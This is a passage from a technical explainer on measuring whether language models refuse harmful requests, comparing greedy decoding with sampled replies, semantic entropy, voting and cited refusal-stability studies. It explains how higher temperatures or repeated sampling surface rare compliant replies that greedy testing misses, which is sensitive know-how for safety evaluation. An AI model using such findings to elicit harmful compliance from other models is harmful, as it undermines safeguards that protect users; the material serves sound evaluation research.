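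Lowering the temperature can also make it harder to predict whether the model will refuse. In case 4, refusals make up 60% of replies at a temperature of 1 but only 53% at 0.5. Refusal and compliance are equally common at about 0.41. Below that, compliance is more common, and its share rises to 100% at zero.

The forum post *coalescence determinism in ways we care about* describes the same effect, and uses "coalescence" for the total probability of the most probable meaning. In its invented example, a model starts each reply with an interjection. At temperature zero it always chooses "Hmm...", which leads to a refusal or a wrong answer. At a moderate temperature it chooses other interjections more often, and these nearly always lead to the preferred answer.

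The post also includes a small experiment with Phi-4. The model was told that users who write "France" almost always mean Germany, instructed to begin with a random interjection, and then asked for the capital of France. "Berlin" was the most common answer at every temperature, but its share was lower at around 0.25 than at either 0 or 1. The experiment used a single prompt, chosen to cause irregular behaviour, so it shows that the effect can occur in a real model but not how common it is.

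### Giving all refusals the same first token

Training can make all refusals begin the same way. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on replies that each started with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for all other replies. The probability of the refusal token then estimates the total probability of refusal before the model writes any text.

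Suppose such training left the probabilities of the replies in the four cases unchanged, and the special token always matched the reply after it. The refusal token would have a probability of 0.70 in cases 1 and 2, 0.40 in case 3 and 0.60 in case 4. Greedy decoding would choose the more probable special token, so the greedy reply would have the most probable meaning in all four cases.

A special token would not change the most probable sequence, so it can correct greedy decoding without correcting a search for that sequence. In case 2, the token for other replies would have a probability of 0.30, and the more probable compliant reply would follow it two thirds of the time. That reply's sequence probability would still be 0.20, four times that of any refusal.

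Jain and colleagues caution that a refusal token doesn't guarantee a refusal, so they used another model to judge the replies. They also let the user set a threshold, and the model produces the refusal token whenever the token's probability exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.25, the model would refuse in all four cases, including the one in which it usually complies.

Another forum post, *thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language*, proposes a similar token. It also suggests separate tokens for impolite and dangerous requests, so that the model could refuse a dangerous request if its token had a probability above 1%. The model would then refuse even if compliance had a probability of nearly 99%, so this rule isn't meant to follow the most probable meaning.

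For models without a special token, one can add up the probabilities of known refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does this with a fixed list that includes "I cannot" and "It is not ethical". Such a total leaves out unlisted wordings, and if an entry is only an opening, the total can include replies that start that way and then comply. In case 2, a list that covered only three of the seven openings would give refusal a probability of 0.30, the same as compliance. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that computing the most probable meaning exactly requires knowing every wording of each meaning, which is rarely possible.

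## Estimating the most probable meaning from samples

Nobody can list every wording of a refusal, but sampling makes this unnecessary, because refusals turn up in samples as often as their total probability, however the model words them. A tester can therefore estimate the most probable meaning in four steps:

1. Draw $n$ independent replies to the same request, at a temperature of 1 and with no tokens cut off.
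2. Sort the replies into meaning classes.
3. Divide the number of replies in each class by $n$.
4. Report the class with the largest share, together with that share and its margin of error.

In symbols, the estimate for a class $c$ is

$$\hat{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \in c\,]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if reply $y_i$ belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. The usual 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. If 70 of 100 replies refuse, the estimate is 0.70, plus or minus 0.09. A meaning that never appears in 100 replies could still have a probability of up to about 3%.

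### Sampling settings

At any other temperature, the shares estimate a different distribution. The model in case 2 of the previous section refuses 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 but 44% at 0.5. Drawing more samples at 0.5 would not correct this error and would make a tester more confident in the wrong answer.

Cutting off improbable tokens can distort the estimate even more. A common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some limit, such as 0.9. Suppose a compliant reply has 20 points at which the model continues with probability 0.95 and turns to a refusal with probability 0.05. Without a cutoff, the model refuses in about 64% of samples, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. With top-p at 0.9, the continuing token alone meets the limit at every point, so the model never refuses.

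Published methods often use such settings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, but with top-p at 0.9 and only the 50 most probable tokens allowed. They found that the details of sampling made little difference to their goal of detecting unreliable answers, but these details can matter a great deal when estimating the probability of a refusal.

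### Counting replies or adding their probabilities

Kuhn and colleagues add up the sequence probabilities of the sampled replies in each class instead of counting them. This can favour the wrong class when the samples cover only some of the wordings, although it seems to use more information. Case 1 of the previous section had 14 refusals with a probability of 0.05 each and two compliant replies with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10. Five samples contain about three distinct refusals on average, and adding up the probabilities of the distinct replies gives an average of 0.158 for refusal and 0.175 for compliance. Counting gives refusal an average of 70% of the samples.

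With enough samples, the sum would become accurate, because every wording would eventually appear. But it stays wrong, however many samples are drawn, if the program adds a reply's probability again each time the reply appears. More probable replies then appear more often and add more each time, so the result is proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities, as in the power distribution with a power of 2. Compliance comes out ahead, 0.05 to 0.035.

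Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token, so that long answers don't get tiny weights. The resulting class totals can exceed 1, so the researchers rescale them. They also tested a version that just counts the answers in each class, and it performed about as well. Counting also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) pools the answers from several models and has every model score every answer, including those it didn't produce, before adding the probabilities. Otherwise, an answer that one model didn't produce would count as impossible for that model. The totals still leave out wordings that no model produced.

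### Grouping by two-way entailment

Researchers usually sort free-form answers with the strict test from the first section, by which two answers share a meaning if each implies the other. Kuhn and colleagues automated this test with DeBERTa, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. The first answer starts a class. The program then compares each later answer with the first member of each existing class. The answer joins a class if DeBERTa outputs "entailment" in both directions, and starts a new class if it matches none. Each comparison includes the question, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about that capital.

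Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets. The program agreed with their labels on 92.7% of the samples for one set and about 95% for the other. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsense and agreement fell to 61%.

The procedure assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so it compares an answer with only one member of a class. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their automated test doesn't guarantee this, so the classes may depend on the order of the answers. They didn't find this to be a noticeable problem in practice.

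A looser test makes the problem easy to see. For short factual claims, Farquhar and colleagues count two answers as the same if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. Suppose the question is when a service was launched, and a model gives these answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1998 | 0.30 |
| 1998 | 0.10 |
| 5 March 1998 | 0.22 |
| 1999 | 0.38 |

"1998" matches both of the full dates, but they contradict each other. The winning class therefore depends on which of the three appears first, even though the model's probabilities are the same. If "1998" appears first, all three form one class with a total of 0.62. If "1 October 1998" appears first, "1998" joins it, and that class wins with 0.40. If "5 March 1998" appears first, its class has only 0.32 and "1999" wins.

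The strict test has the opposite fault of separating answers most people would count as the same. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and another gave only the year. A full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the date, so the program counted two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

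Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured such failures. They took 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, for example "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29 out of 1. General-purpose text encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers, had the reverse problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that differed only in the key fact and so contradicted each other.

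Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for this purpose. It reads the question with one answer at a time, and it is trained to give two correct answers to the same question similar representations and an incorrect answer a different one. They added it to four existing methods for detecting wrong answers, and it improved the results in 120 of 126 comparisons. It also needs much less computation for large samples, since it processes each answer once instead of comparing every pair.

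These results are about detecting wrong answers, so they don't directly show that the encoder finds the most probable meaning more often. The encoder's training also relies on questions with one correct answer, which a harmful request doesn't have. Its output is a degree of similarity, so sorting into classes requires a cut-off, and the resulting test may again fail to be transitive.

For refusal and compliance, a tester can avoid the order problem by defining the classes beforehand and judging each reply separately against the definitions. However, drawing more samples doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors. If refusals have a true share of 0.55 and the judge mistakes one refusal in ten for compliance but makes no other errors, the measured share of refusals approaches 0.495 as the sample grows, and compliance wrongly appears more probable.

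### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues use the class totals to compute a measure of uncertainty called semantic entropy, which is the entropy of those totals:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log_2 p(c \mid x)$$

In their example from the first section, two wordings of Paris have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and London has 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 1.36 bits, but the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.89 bits come from the choice between the two wordings of Paris. In general, the entropy over strings equals the semantic entropy plus the average entropy within the classes, weighted by their total probabilities.

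The largest class must have a probability of at least $2^{-SE}$, by the same entropy bound that applies to the wordings within a class. For 0.47 bits this minimum is about 0.72, and the class's true probability is 0.9.

A model's sampled answers tend to vary more in meaning when it gets a question wrong. Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 different meanings among ten samples for trivia questions that their largest model got wrong, and 1.89 for those it got right. Farquhar and colleagues compared measures of uncertainty by the chance that a wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, because those answers all have the same meaning.

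Farquhar and colleagues checked the accuracy of a single reply sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and Kuhn and colleagues checked a reply produced by a form of beam search. Neither team used the largest class as the model's answer, so their results show how well the spread of meanings predicts errors in those replies, but not whether the largest class would have been a better answer.

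### How the choice of classes decides the winner

Even with perfect sorting, we still have to decide which differences in meaning should count. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.45 (0.25 flatly and 0.20 with an explanation), complies fully with probability 0.30, and complies partly with probability 0.25, for example by giving only some of the steps.

| Classes | Totals | Most probable meaning |
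|---|---|---|
| Refusal, full compliance, partial compliance | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | Refusal |
| Refusal, any harmful content | 0.45, 0.55 | Harmful content |
| Full compliance, anything less | 0.30, 0.70 | Anything less |
| Flat refusal, explained refusal, full compliance, partial compliance | 0.25, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 | Full compliance |

All four results are correct, but they measure different things. Merging full and partial compliance shows whether a user is likely to receive harmful material, while merging partial compliance with refusal shows how often the model carries out the whole request. A tester who chooses the classes after seeing the replies can get almost any result, so it's better to choose them beforehand.

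A class with more than half of the probability remains the most probable however the other classes are merged, but splitting it can make another class more probable than any of its parts.

### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends mainly on the gap between the two largest classes. If their true probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number that reduces the chance of the second overtaking the first to about 5% is roughly

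$$n \approx 2.7 \times \frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The factor 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. When there are only two classes, the formula and exact calculations for small samples give these numbers:

| True share of the more probable meaning | Samples for an error of about 5% or less |
|---|---|
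| 0.90 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 65 |
| 0.55 | 270 |
| 0.51 | 6,800 |

If the most probable meaning has a true probability of 0.70, the majority of 11 samples will have the wrong meaning about 8% of the time. At 0.55, this rises to about 37%. Merging classes can therefore make the most probable meaning harder to identify, as well as change which meaning it is. In the example above, about 90 samples are enough to show that refusal (0.45) is more probable than full compliance (0.30), but about 270 are needed to show that harmful content (0.55) is more probable than refusal (0.45).

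Since the gap is unknown at the start, some programs draw samples in small batches. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) describes earlier methods that stop when the answers show a strong consensus or the budget runs out. This saves samples on easy questions, but each check is another chance to stop on a misleading early lead, so the usual margin of error is too narrow. The paper's own method starts all the replies at once and abandons the less promising ones early. The remaining replies are no longer a random sample, so their shares don't estimate the probabilities of the meanings.

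### When to commit to one meaning

If two meanings are nearly tied, it may be better to report both. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, give a rule for deciding when to do so. They fine-tune several versions of a model on the same data, with different training settings, and compute each version's probability for each meaning. A meaning's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest of these values. The system commits to a meaning only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every other meaning. Otherwise it returns all the meanings that remain possible.

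The rule also adds the probability of replies the search did not reach to every meaning's upper limit. Suppose three versions give refusal 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52, and compliance 0.36, 0.40 and 0.42, leaving 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 unexplored. Compliance then has at most 0.48 in any version and refusal has at least 0.52 in all of them, so the system commits to refusal. If a fourth version gave refusal 0.45 and compliance 0.40, with 0.15 unexplored, compliance could have as much as 0.55 in that version, so the system would return both meanings.

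Manchingal and colleagues tested the rule on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, where the rule compares answer tokens instead of meanings, the models answered 73–91% of questions and got 89–98% of those right. On open questions, they report that the rule was more accurate than semantic entropy when both methods answered the same proportion of questions.

Disagreement between the versions is a different kind of uncertainty from sampling error, but a tester with one model can apply the same rule to margins of error. If 100 replies split 70 to 30 between two meanings, the ranges are 0.61–0.79 and 0.21–0.39, which is clear enough to commit to the more common meaning. If they split 55 to 45, the ranges overlap, so the result is not clear enough.

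Sampled replies sometimes differ in meaning because the request is unclear. Vashurin and colleagues give the example "Who won the race?", which a model might answer with certainty if the user specified the race. They generate several clarified versions of a request and measure how much of the uncertainty disappears. If most of it disappears, asking the user what they meant is more useful than drawing more samples.

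### Voting over final answers

Voting applies the same counting procedure to questions with short final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many reasoning traces for each question, ignored everything except the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and chose the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\,a_i = a\,]$$

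Wang and colleagues called this self-consistency. It estimates which answer has the largest total probability over all traces under the sampling settings used. They used temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 and usually allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so the selected answer may differ from the most probable answer at a temperature of 1.

The original gains over greedy decoding were large. The table gives some of the results for 40 samples per question.

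| Model | Test | Greedy | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| PaLM-540B | AQuA (algebra) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| PaLM-540B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | GSM8K | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| UL2-20B | GSM8K | 4.1% | 7.3% |

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its whole transcript. On GSM8K, this reduced PaLM's accuracy from 74.4% to 59.9%, little better than greedy decoding. This may be because probable replies get a double advantage, as in case 1. Weighting by the average probability per token barely changed the accuracy (74.1%), because the averages were nearly the same for all transcripts.

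Voting improves accuracy only where the most common answer is correct. Suppose 40% of a model's samples give the right answer. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer wins a vote over enough samples. If they all give the same wrong answer, a single sample is still right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of 11 samples is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more samples lowers that figure further.

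Later results are less favourable. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that with newer models the gains level off early, and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples. The paper attributes the fall to noise on problems the models could already solve. But larger samples make a vote less noisy, so another likely cause is that the vote more reliably picks the most common answer on problems where that answer is wrong.

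*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, which hurts voting. Reasoning also makes errors rarer, and it cuts by a factor of 2.7 the number of problems where the variety of answers decides the vote. The paper compares seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with a plain majority vote, across eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was reliably better. It also cites a finding by Bahuguna that voting lowers accuracy on most hard science problems.

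Small models can lose correct answers too. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) compares greedy decoding with a vote of five samples and divides the difference in accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{gain from voting} = P(\text{only the vote is right}) - P(\text{only the greedy answer is right})$$

The second part is negligible for large models but not for small ones. The worst case was a compressed Qwen model with half a billion parameters, for which the greedy answer was right and the vote wrong on 7% of competition mathematics problems. Voting solved only about one problem in ten in that test. Some of these losses are probably sampling error, because five samples are too few to identify the most common answer reliably when a model's answers vary so much.

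### Choosing the reply most similar to the others

Voting needs answers that either match or don't. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses degrees of similarity instead, and returns the sampled reply that is most similar to the others on average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

The "risk" is the expected dissimilarity between the chosen reply and another reply drawn from the model. Eikema and Aziz recommended this kind of rule for translation, where two good translations rarely match word for word. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sketches a similar score for numerical answers, in which similarity falls as the squared distance between two numbers grows. It adds this score to a separate rating of each answer's quality.

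The reply this method returns depends on how similarity is defined. If only identical strings count as similar, it returns the most frequent string in the sample, which is the most probable sequence if the sample is large enough. If similarity is 1 for two replies in the same meaning class and 0 otherwise, it returns a reply from the largest class, as voting would.

With intermediate degrees of similarity, the method can return a reply from the least probable class. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.45, complies fully with probability 0.30 and complies partly with probability 0.25. Suppose also that a partial reply has a similarity of 0.5 to a refusal and 0.6 to full compliance, while refusal and full compliance have no similarity to each other. In a large sample, refusals score 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575 and full compliance scores 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45. Partial compliance scores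 highest, at 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.655, so the method returns a partly harmful reply.

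## How often sampled replies contradict the greedy reply on refusing

Several research teams have compared greedy and sampled replies to harmful requests, and the samples often differ from the greedy reply on whether to refuse. The greedy reply fails to express the most probable meaning only if most samples differ from it, so a few differing samples aren't enough to show this.

### A few samples or most of them

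Suppose a model refuses a request under greedy decoding and complies in 5% of samples at a temperature of 1. Ten samples will include at least one compliant reply about 40% of the time. Among 100 such requests, about 40 will have a sample that contradicts the greedy reply, even though refusing is more probable than complying on all 100. The chance that six or more of the ten samples comply is about three in a million.

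A single compliant sample matters for safety because it shows that a user could receive harmful material. But most samples would have to comply to suggest that the model is like case 3 above, where the greedy reply refuses even though the model is more likely to comply.

The majority also has to appear at a temperature of 1. Suppose that at this temperature, one first token that leads to refusal has a probability of 0.60, and eight that lead to compliance have 0.05 each. At a temperature of 2, the model complies about 70% of the time, so most samples contradict the greedy refusal, even though refusal is still the most probable meaning at a temperature of 1.

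None of the studies below reports how often most samples at temperature 1 contradict the greedy reply, but two give figures that put an upper bound on how often this happens.

### Requests on which the decision changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with no tokens cut off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The paper's statistics differ between versions, but in the fourth and latest, from October 2026, not all 20 replies got the same label on 18–28% of requests, depending on the model.

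A request counts as changed if even one of its 20 labels differs, so the share of changed requests is only an upper limit on how often most samples contradict the greedy reply. The limit is lower with only two labels. In Larsen's comparison of labelling rules, the share of changed requests fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

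Sampling does not cause all of the changes. At a temperature of zero, the label still changed among the five replies on 7.8% of requests on average, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Rounding errors are one likely cause, since Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text all five times for only 17.6% of requests. Inconsistent labelling by the judge, Claude, is another. Qwen 2.5's five greedy replies were identical on 154 requests, but Claude gave them mixed labels on nine of those. When Larsen kept only the replies that Claude and a second judge had labelled alike, the share of requests with a change fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

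Larsen also measured, for Llama 3.1 8B only, how often a single sample had the same label as the majority of the five samples. At a temperature of 1, it did 90.3% of the time. Most requests therefore have a clear majority at that temperature. This doesn't show whether that majority agrees with the greedy reply, because Larsen compared each sample only with others at the same temperature.

Some of the changes may be more than rare slips. Four models and 876 requests make 3,504 model-request pairs, and in 454 of them at least one of the 20 replies complied fully. For these pairs, Larsen calculated the average number of tries needed to get a compliant reply. The median was two, which corresponds to complying about half the time. But the 20 replies include the five greedy ones, and the greedy reply may also comply on many of these requests, in which case a compliant sampled reply doesn't contradict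 it.

Larsen has made the data public, so someone could compare each request's greedy label with its majority label at a temperature of 1. Five samples per request would be too few to settle the close cases, though.

### How many greedy refusals stay refusals

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard and colleagues measured how often sampled replies agree with the greedy reply on whether to refuse. They gave seven models 2,650 requests from three public test sets, 1,300 that a model should refuse and 1,350 that it should answer. For each request, they generated one greedy reply, plus ten samples at each of three temperatures (1, 1.5 and 2). Three other models judged by majority vote whether each reply was a refusal. Depending on the model, between 1,107 and 1,313 of the greedy replies were refusals.

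At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of samples on these requests were still refusals. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent reply that didn't refuse. These figures come from a heavily altered distribution. With Llama-3.1-8B's usual settings, almost every reply at that temperature was nonsense, so the researchers had to use a different cutoff for improbable tokens.

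The results at a temperature of 1 are closer to the model's own distribution. Between 94.0% and 99.7% of samples were still refusals, depending on the model and test set. The share of requests with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 3.2% and 17.2%.

Howard and colleagues made these measurements because they wanted to keep a model's greedy refusals at high temperatures. Their method starts a greedy reply, returns it if it opens like a refusal, and otherwise discards it and samples a reply as usual. At a temperature of 2, it raised the share of greedy refusals that stayed refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. If the model usually complies with a request but its greedy reply refuses, the method would return the refusal, which is the less probable meaning. A developer presumably wants this for harmful requests.

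### An upper limit on contradiction by the majority

Howard and colleagues' two sets of figures can be combined to limit how often most samples contradict a greedy refusal. Let $m$ be the average share of samples that are not coherent refusals, $a$ the share of requests with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten, and $f$ the share with six or more. Each request in the last group adds at least 0.6 to the total behind $m$, and each of the other requests in $a$ adds at least 0.1. So

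$$m \geq 0.6f + 0.1(a - f), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f \leq 2m - 0.2a$$

For Gemma-4-E4B at a temperature of 1, $m$ is 5.5% and $a$ is 16.9%, so $f$ is at most 7.7%. The table gives the results for all seven models. The second and last columns are calculated from the paper's figures, with the three test sets combined.

| Model | Samples that still refuse | Requests with at least one non-refusal in ten | Most that could have six or more |
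|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 17.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 10.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.0% | 14.2% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.1% | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.5% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 97.7% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

Therefore, at most 8% of each model's greedy refusals are contradicted by a majority of samples. The true share may be much lower than this limit, or even zero. Among requests with any non-refusals, at most about three or four samples in ten were non-refusals on average. If every such request had three or four, no majority would contradict the greedy reply, but if some had one and others had nine, several would. At a temperature of 2, the same calculation gives limits between 6% and 24%.

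These limits depend on how the researchers sampled and labelled the replies. They excluded improbable tokens even at a temperature of 1. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they set top-p to 0.8 and sampled from at most the 20 most probable tokens. This probably keeps samples closer to the greedy reply, so the model's own distribution may contain more contradictions. They also stopped every reply at 128 tokens, which would hide any later refusal.

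The judges may also count too many refusals. Three of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, 25 of which the judges had called refusals. The researchers agreed with the judges on all 25 non-refusals, but by majority they classed five of the 25 refusals as non-refusals. All five were close calls on which the three had disagreed. Some contradictions may therefore be missing from the figures, and some of the greedy refusals may not have been refusals.

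Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. On requests that the model refused under greedy decoding, about 1.3% of Howard and colleagues' samples at a temperature of 1 were not coherent refusals, while 9.7% of Larsen's samples had a different label from the majority. The two numbers measure different things. Larsen included requests that the model didn't refuse under greedy decoding, used three labels instead of two, and didn't cut off any tokens. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

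### Which greedy refusals are less stable

A model sometimes refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Such refusals seem to be much less stable than refusals of requests the model should refuse. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 1,107 greedy refusals, 1,019 were to requests it should refuse and 88 to requests it should answer. At a temperature of 1, about 4.4% of the samples for the first group were not coherent refusals. Given the total for all 1,107, the figure for the second group must be about 19%.

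Refusals in unusual words are also less stable. Howard and colleagues detect refusals by comparing a reply's opening with a list of known phrases, which missed 2.5–20.3% of greedy refusals, depending on the model. For the requests that led to these missed refusals, 21–40% of samples at a temperature of 2 were non-refusals, while across all greedy refusals only 4.5–15% of samples were anything other than coherent refusals. Only 31 of the missed refusals, out of 8,512 greedy refusals in total, opened as if the model were going to comply. About a third of the samples for those requests were non-refusals.

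Larsen also found that requests a model complied with more often had less stable labels, with a correlation between −0.47 and −0.70 depending on the model. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a request that a model always refuses has a compliance rate of zero and a label that never changes. Among requests that a model mostly refuses, more compliance therefore always means more disagreement.

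### When the greedy reply doesn't refuse

The reverse error can also happen, as in case 2 above, where the greedy reply complies but the model usually refuses. There is less evidence about how often it does. Howard and colleagues looked at requests whose greedy reply was harmless but didn't refuse, and found that 0.72% to 1.40% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful. Even for the model with the highest rate, at most about 2.3% of these requests could have had six or more harmful samples in ten.

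The low rate is not surprising, because most of these requests were harmless. For Llama, about four fifths of the requests it didn't refuse were ones it should answer. The result also provides no evidence about harmful greedy replies, which would matter most for a case like case 2.

Other figures in the paper show that sampling sometimes produces a refusal where greedy decoding did not. Gemma-4-E2B should refuse 200 of the requests in one test set, XSTest. It refused 167 of them under greedy decoding, and an average of 170.1 in each round of sampling at a temperature of 2. Those 167 requests can account for at most 167 refusals per round, so the other 33 must have produced at least 3.1 per round on average. That minimum is over 9% of the samples for those 33 requests, far from a majority.

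### Averages and rare replies

Some researchers report only how often a model gives harmful replies on average, at different temperatures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that models based on Llama were always more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while models based on Mistral showed no clear difference. (The *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) experiments used five versions of each model, trained with different random seeds.)

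The average compliance rate can be higher under sampling than under greedy decoding even if most samples agree with the greedy reply on every request. If a model refuses 100 requests under greedy decoding and complies with each of them in 10% of samples, the average rises from zero to 10%, but refusal is still the most probable meaning for every request. The average can also stay the same when most samples contradict the greedy reply on many requests. Suppose the model complies with 10 of the 100 requests under greedy decoding, but with each of those in only 20% of samples. It refuses another 10 under greedy decoding but complies with each of those in 80% of samples, and it always refuses the remaining 80. The average is 10% for both greedy and sampled replies, but the greedy reply differs from the most probable meaning on 20 requests.

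Real models may show some cancelling of this kind. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) collected about 322,000 replies from nine models at six temperatures and three levels of numerical precision. Their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% in the less safe models at a temperature of 1, even where the average rate of harmful replies changed only modestly. If one differing reply is enough to make a decision unstable, that 53.0% may include no request on which most samples contradict the greedy reply.

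Prasad and Pal also studied quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. For most models, it had less effect than temperature. With 4-bit numbers, the rate of harmful replies stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models, but it rose from 18.5% to 36.0% for the weakest, SmolLM3-3B. Combining quantisation with a change in temperature usually did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

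Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that testing a model on one fixed reply per request hides much of its behaviour. They report that this approach underestimated the risk of dangerous replies in their safety tests, where such replies were rare and appeared only when they drew many samples and varied the requests. Varying the requests makes it harder to compare sampled replies with the greedy reply, because a new wording can also change the greedy reply.

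The same distinction applies to Joshi and colleagues' tests of mathematical and everyday reasoning. They drew 8, 16 or 32 samples per question at a temperature of around 0.7. They call a wrong greedy answer a "collapsed failure" if a correct line of reasoning appears among the samples. One correct sample in 32 shows that the model can reach the correct answer, but not that this answer is its most probable one.

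### What a tester can infer from one greedy refusal

For models like the seven that Howard and colleagues tested, one greedy refusal is fairly good evidence that refusal is the most probable meaning. The seven are open and fairly small, and they replied without step-by-step reasoning, so the result may not hold for the largest models or for reasoning models.

A few samples can make the evidence from a greedy refusal much stronger. Suppose that when the greedy reply refuses a request, there is an 8% chance that the model usually complies, meaning that a sampled reply complies with probability at least one half. For such a request, the chance that three samples all refuse is at most one in eight. If all three do refuse, the chance that the model usually complies therefore falls from 8% to about 1%.

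A greedy refusal is weak evidence that the model never complies. Even ten sampled refusals are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a compliance rate of up to about 26%, and for a dangerous request even 1% may be too high. Testers who want to rule out rare compliance need far more than ten samples.

A tester who has the next-token probabilities can learn more from the greedy reply without sampling. If the reply's opening always leads to a refusal, the probability of that opening is a lower bound on the probability of refusal. For example, if the opening "I can't help with that request" has a probability of 0.97, the model refuses at least 97% of the time. If it has a probability of 0.30, the other 70% of replies may also be refusals, or the model may usually comply.

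Recording these probabilities can also reveal changes that don't appear in the greedy text. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* (2026) describes a defended model whose top token stayed the same while probability moved from refusal to compliance. For example, if the probability of the refusal's opening fell from 0.97 to 0.55, greedy decoding could still return the same refusal, but the model might comply in up to 45% of samples.

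## Whether real refusals vary more in wording than compliance

The evidence suggests that most chat models have more ways to comply with a request than to refuse it, whereas cases 1 and 2 assume many ways to refuse and only a few to comply. Chat models' refusals usually begin with the same few words, and their compliant replies are probably longer on average, which allows more wordings.

### How refusals begin

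*Refusal-Gated Decoding* includes a test of Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmful requests. Greedy decoding gave 91 refusals, and 87 of them began "I'm sorry, but I". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports similar repetition in two older models, using 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

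Greedy replies show which opening is most probable for a model, but not how probable it is. If "I'm sorry" had a probability of 0.3 and ten other refusal openings had 0.07 each, every greedy reply would still begin "I'm sorry".

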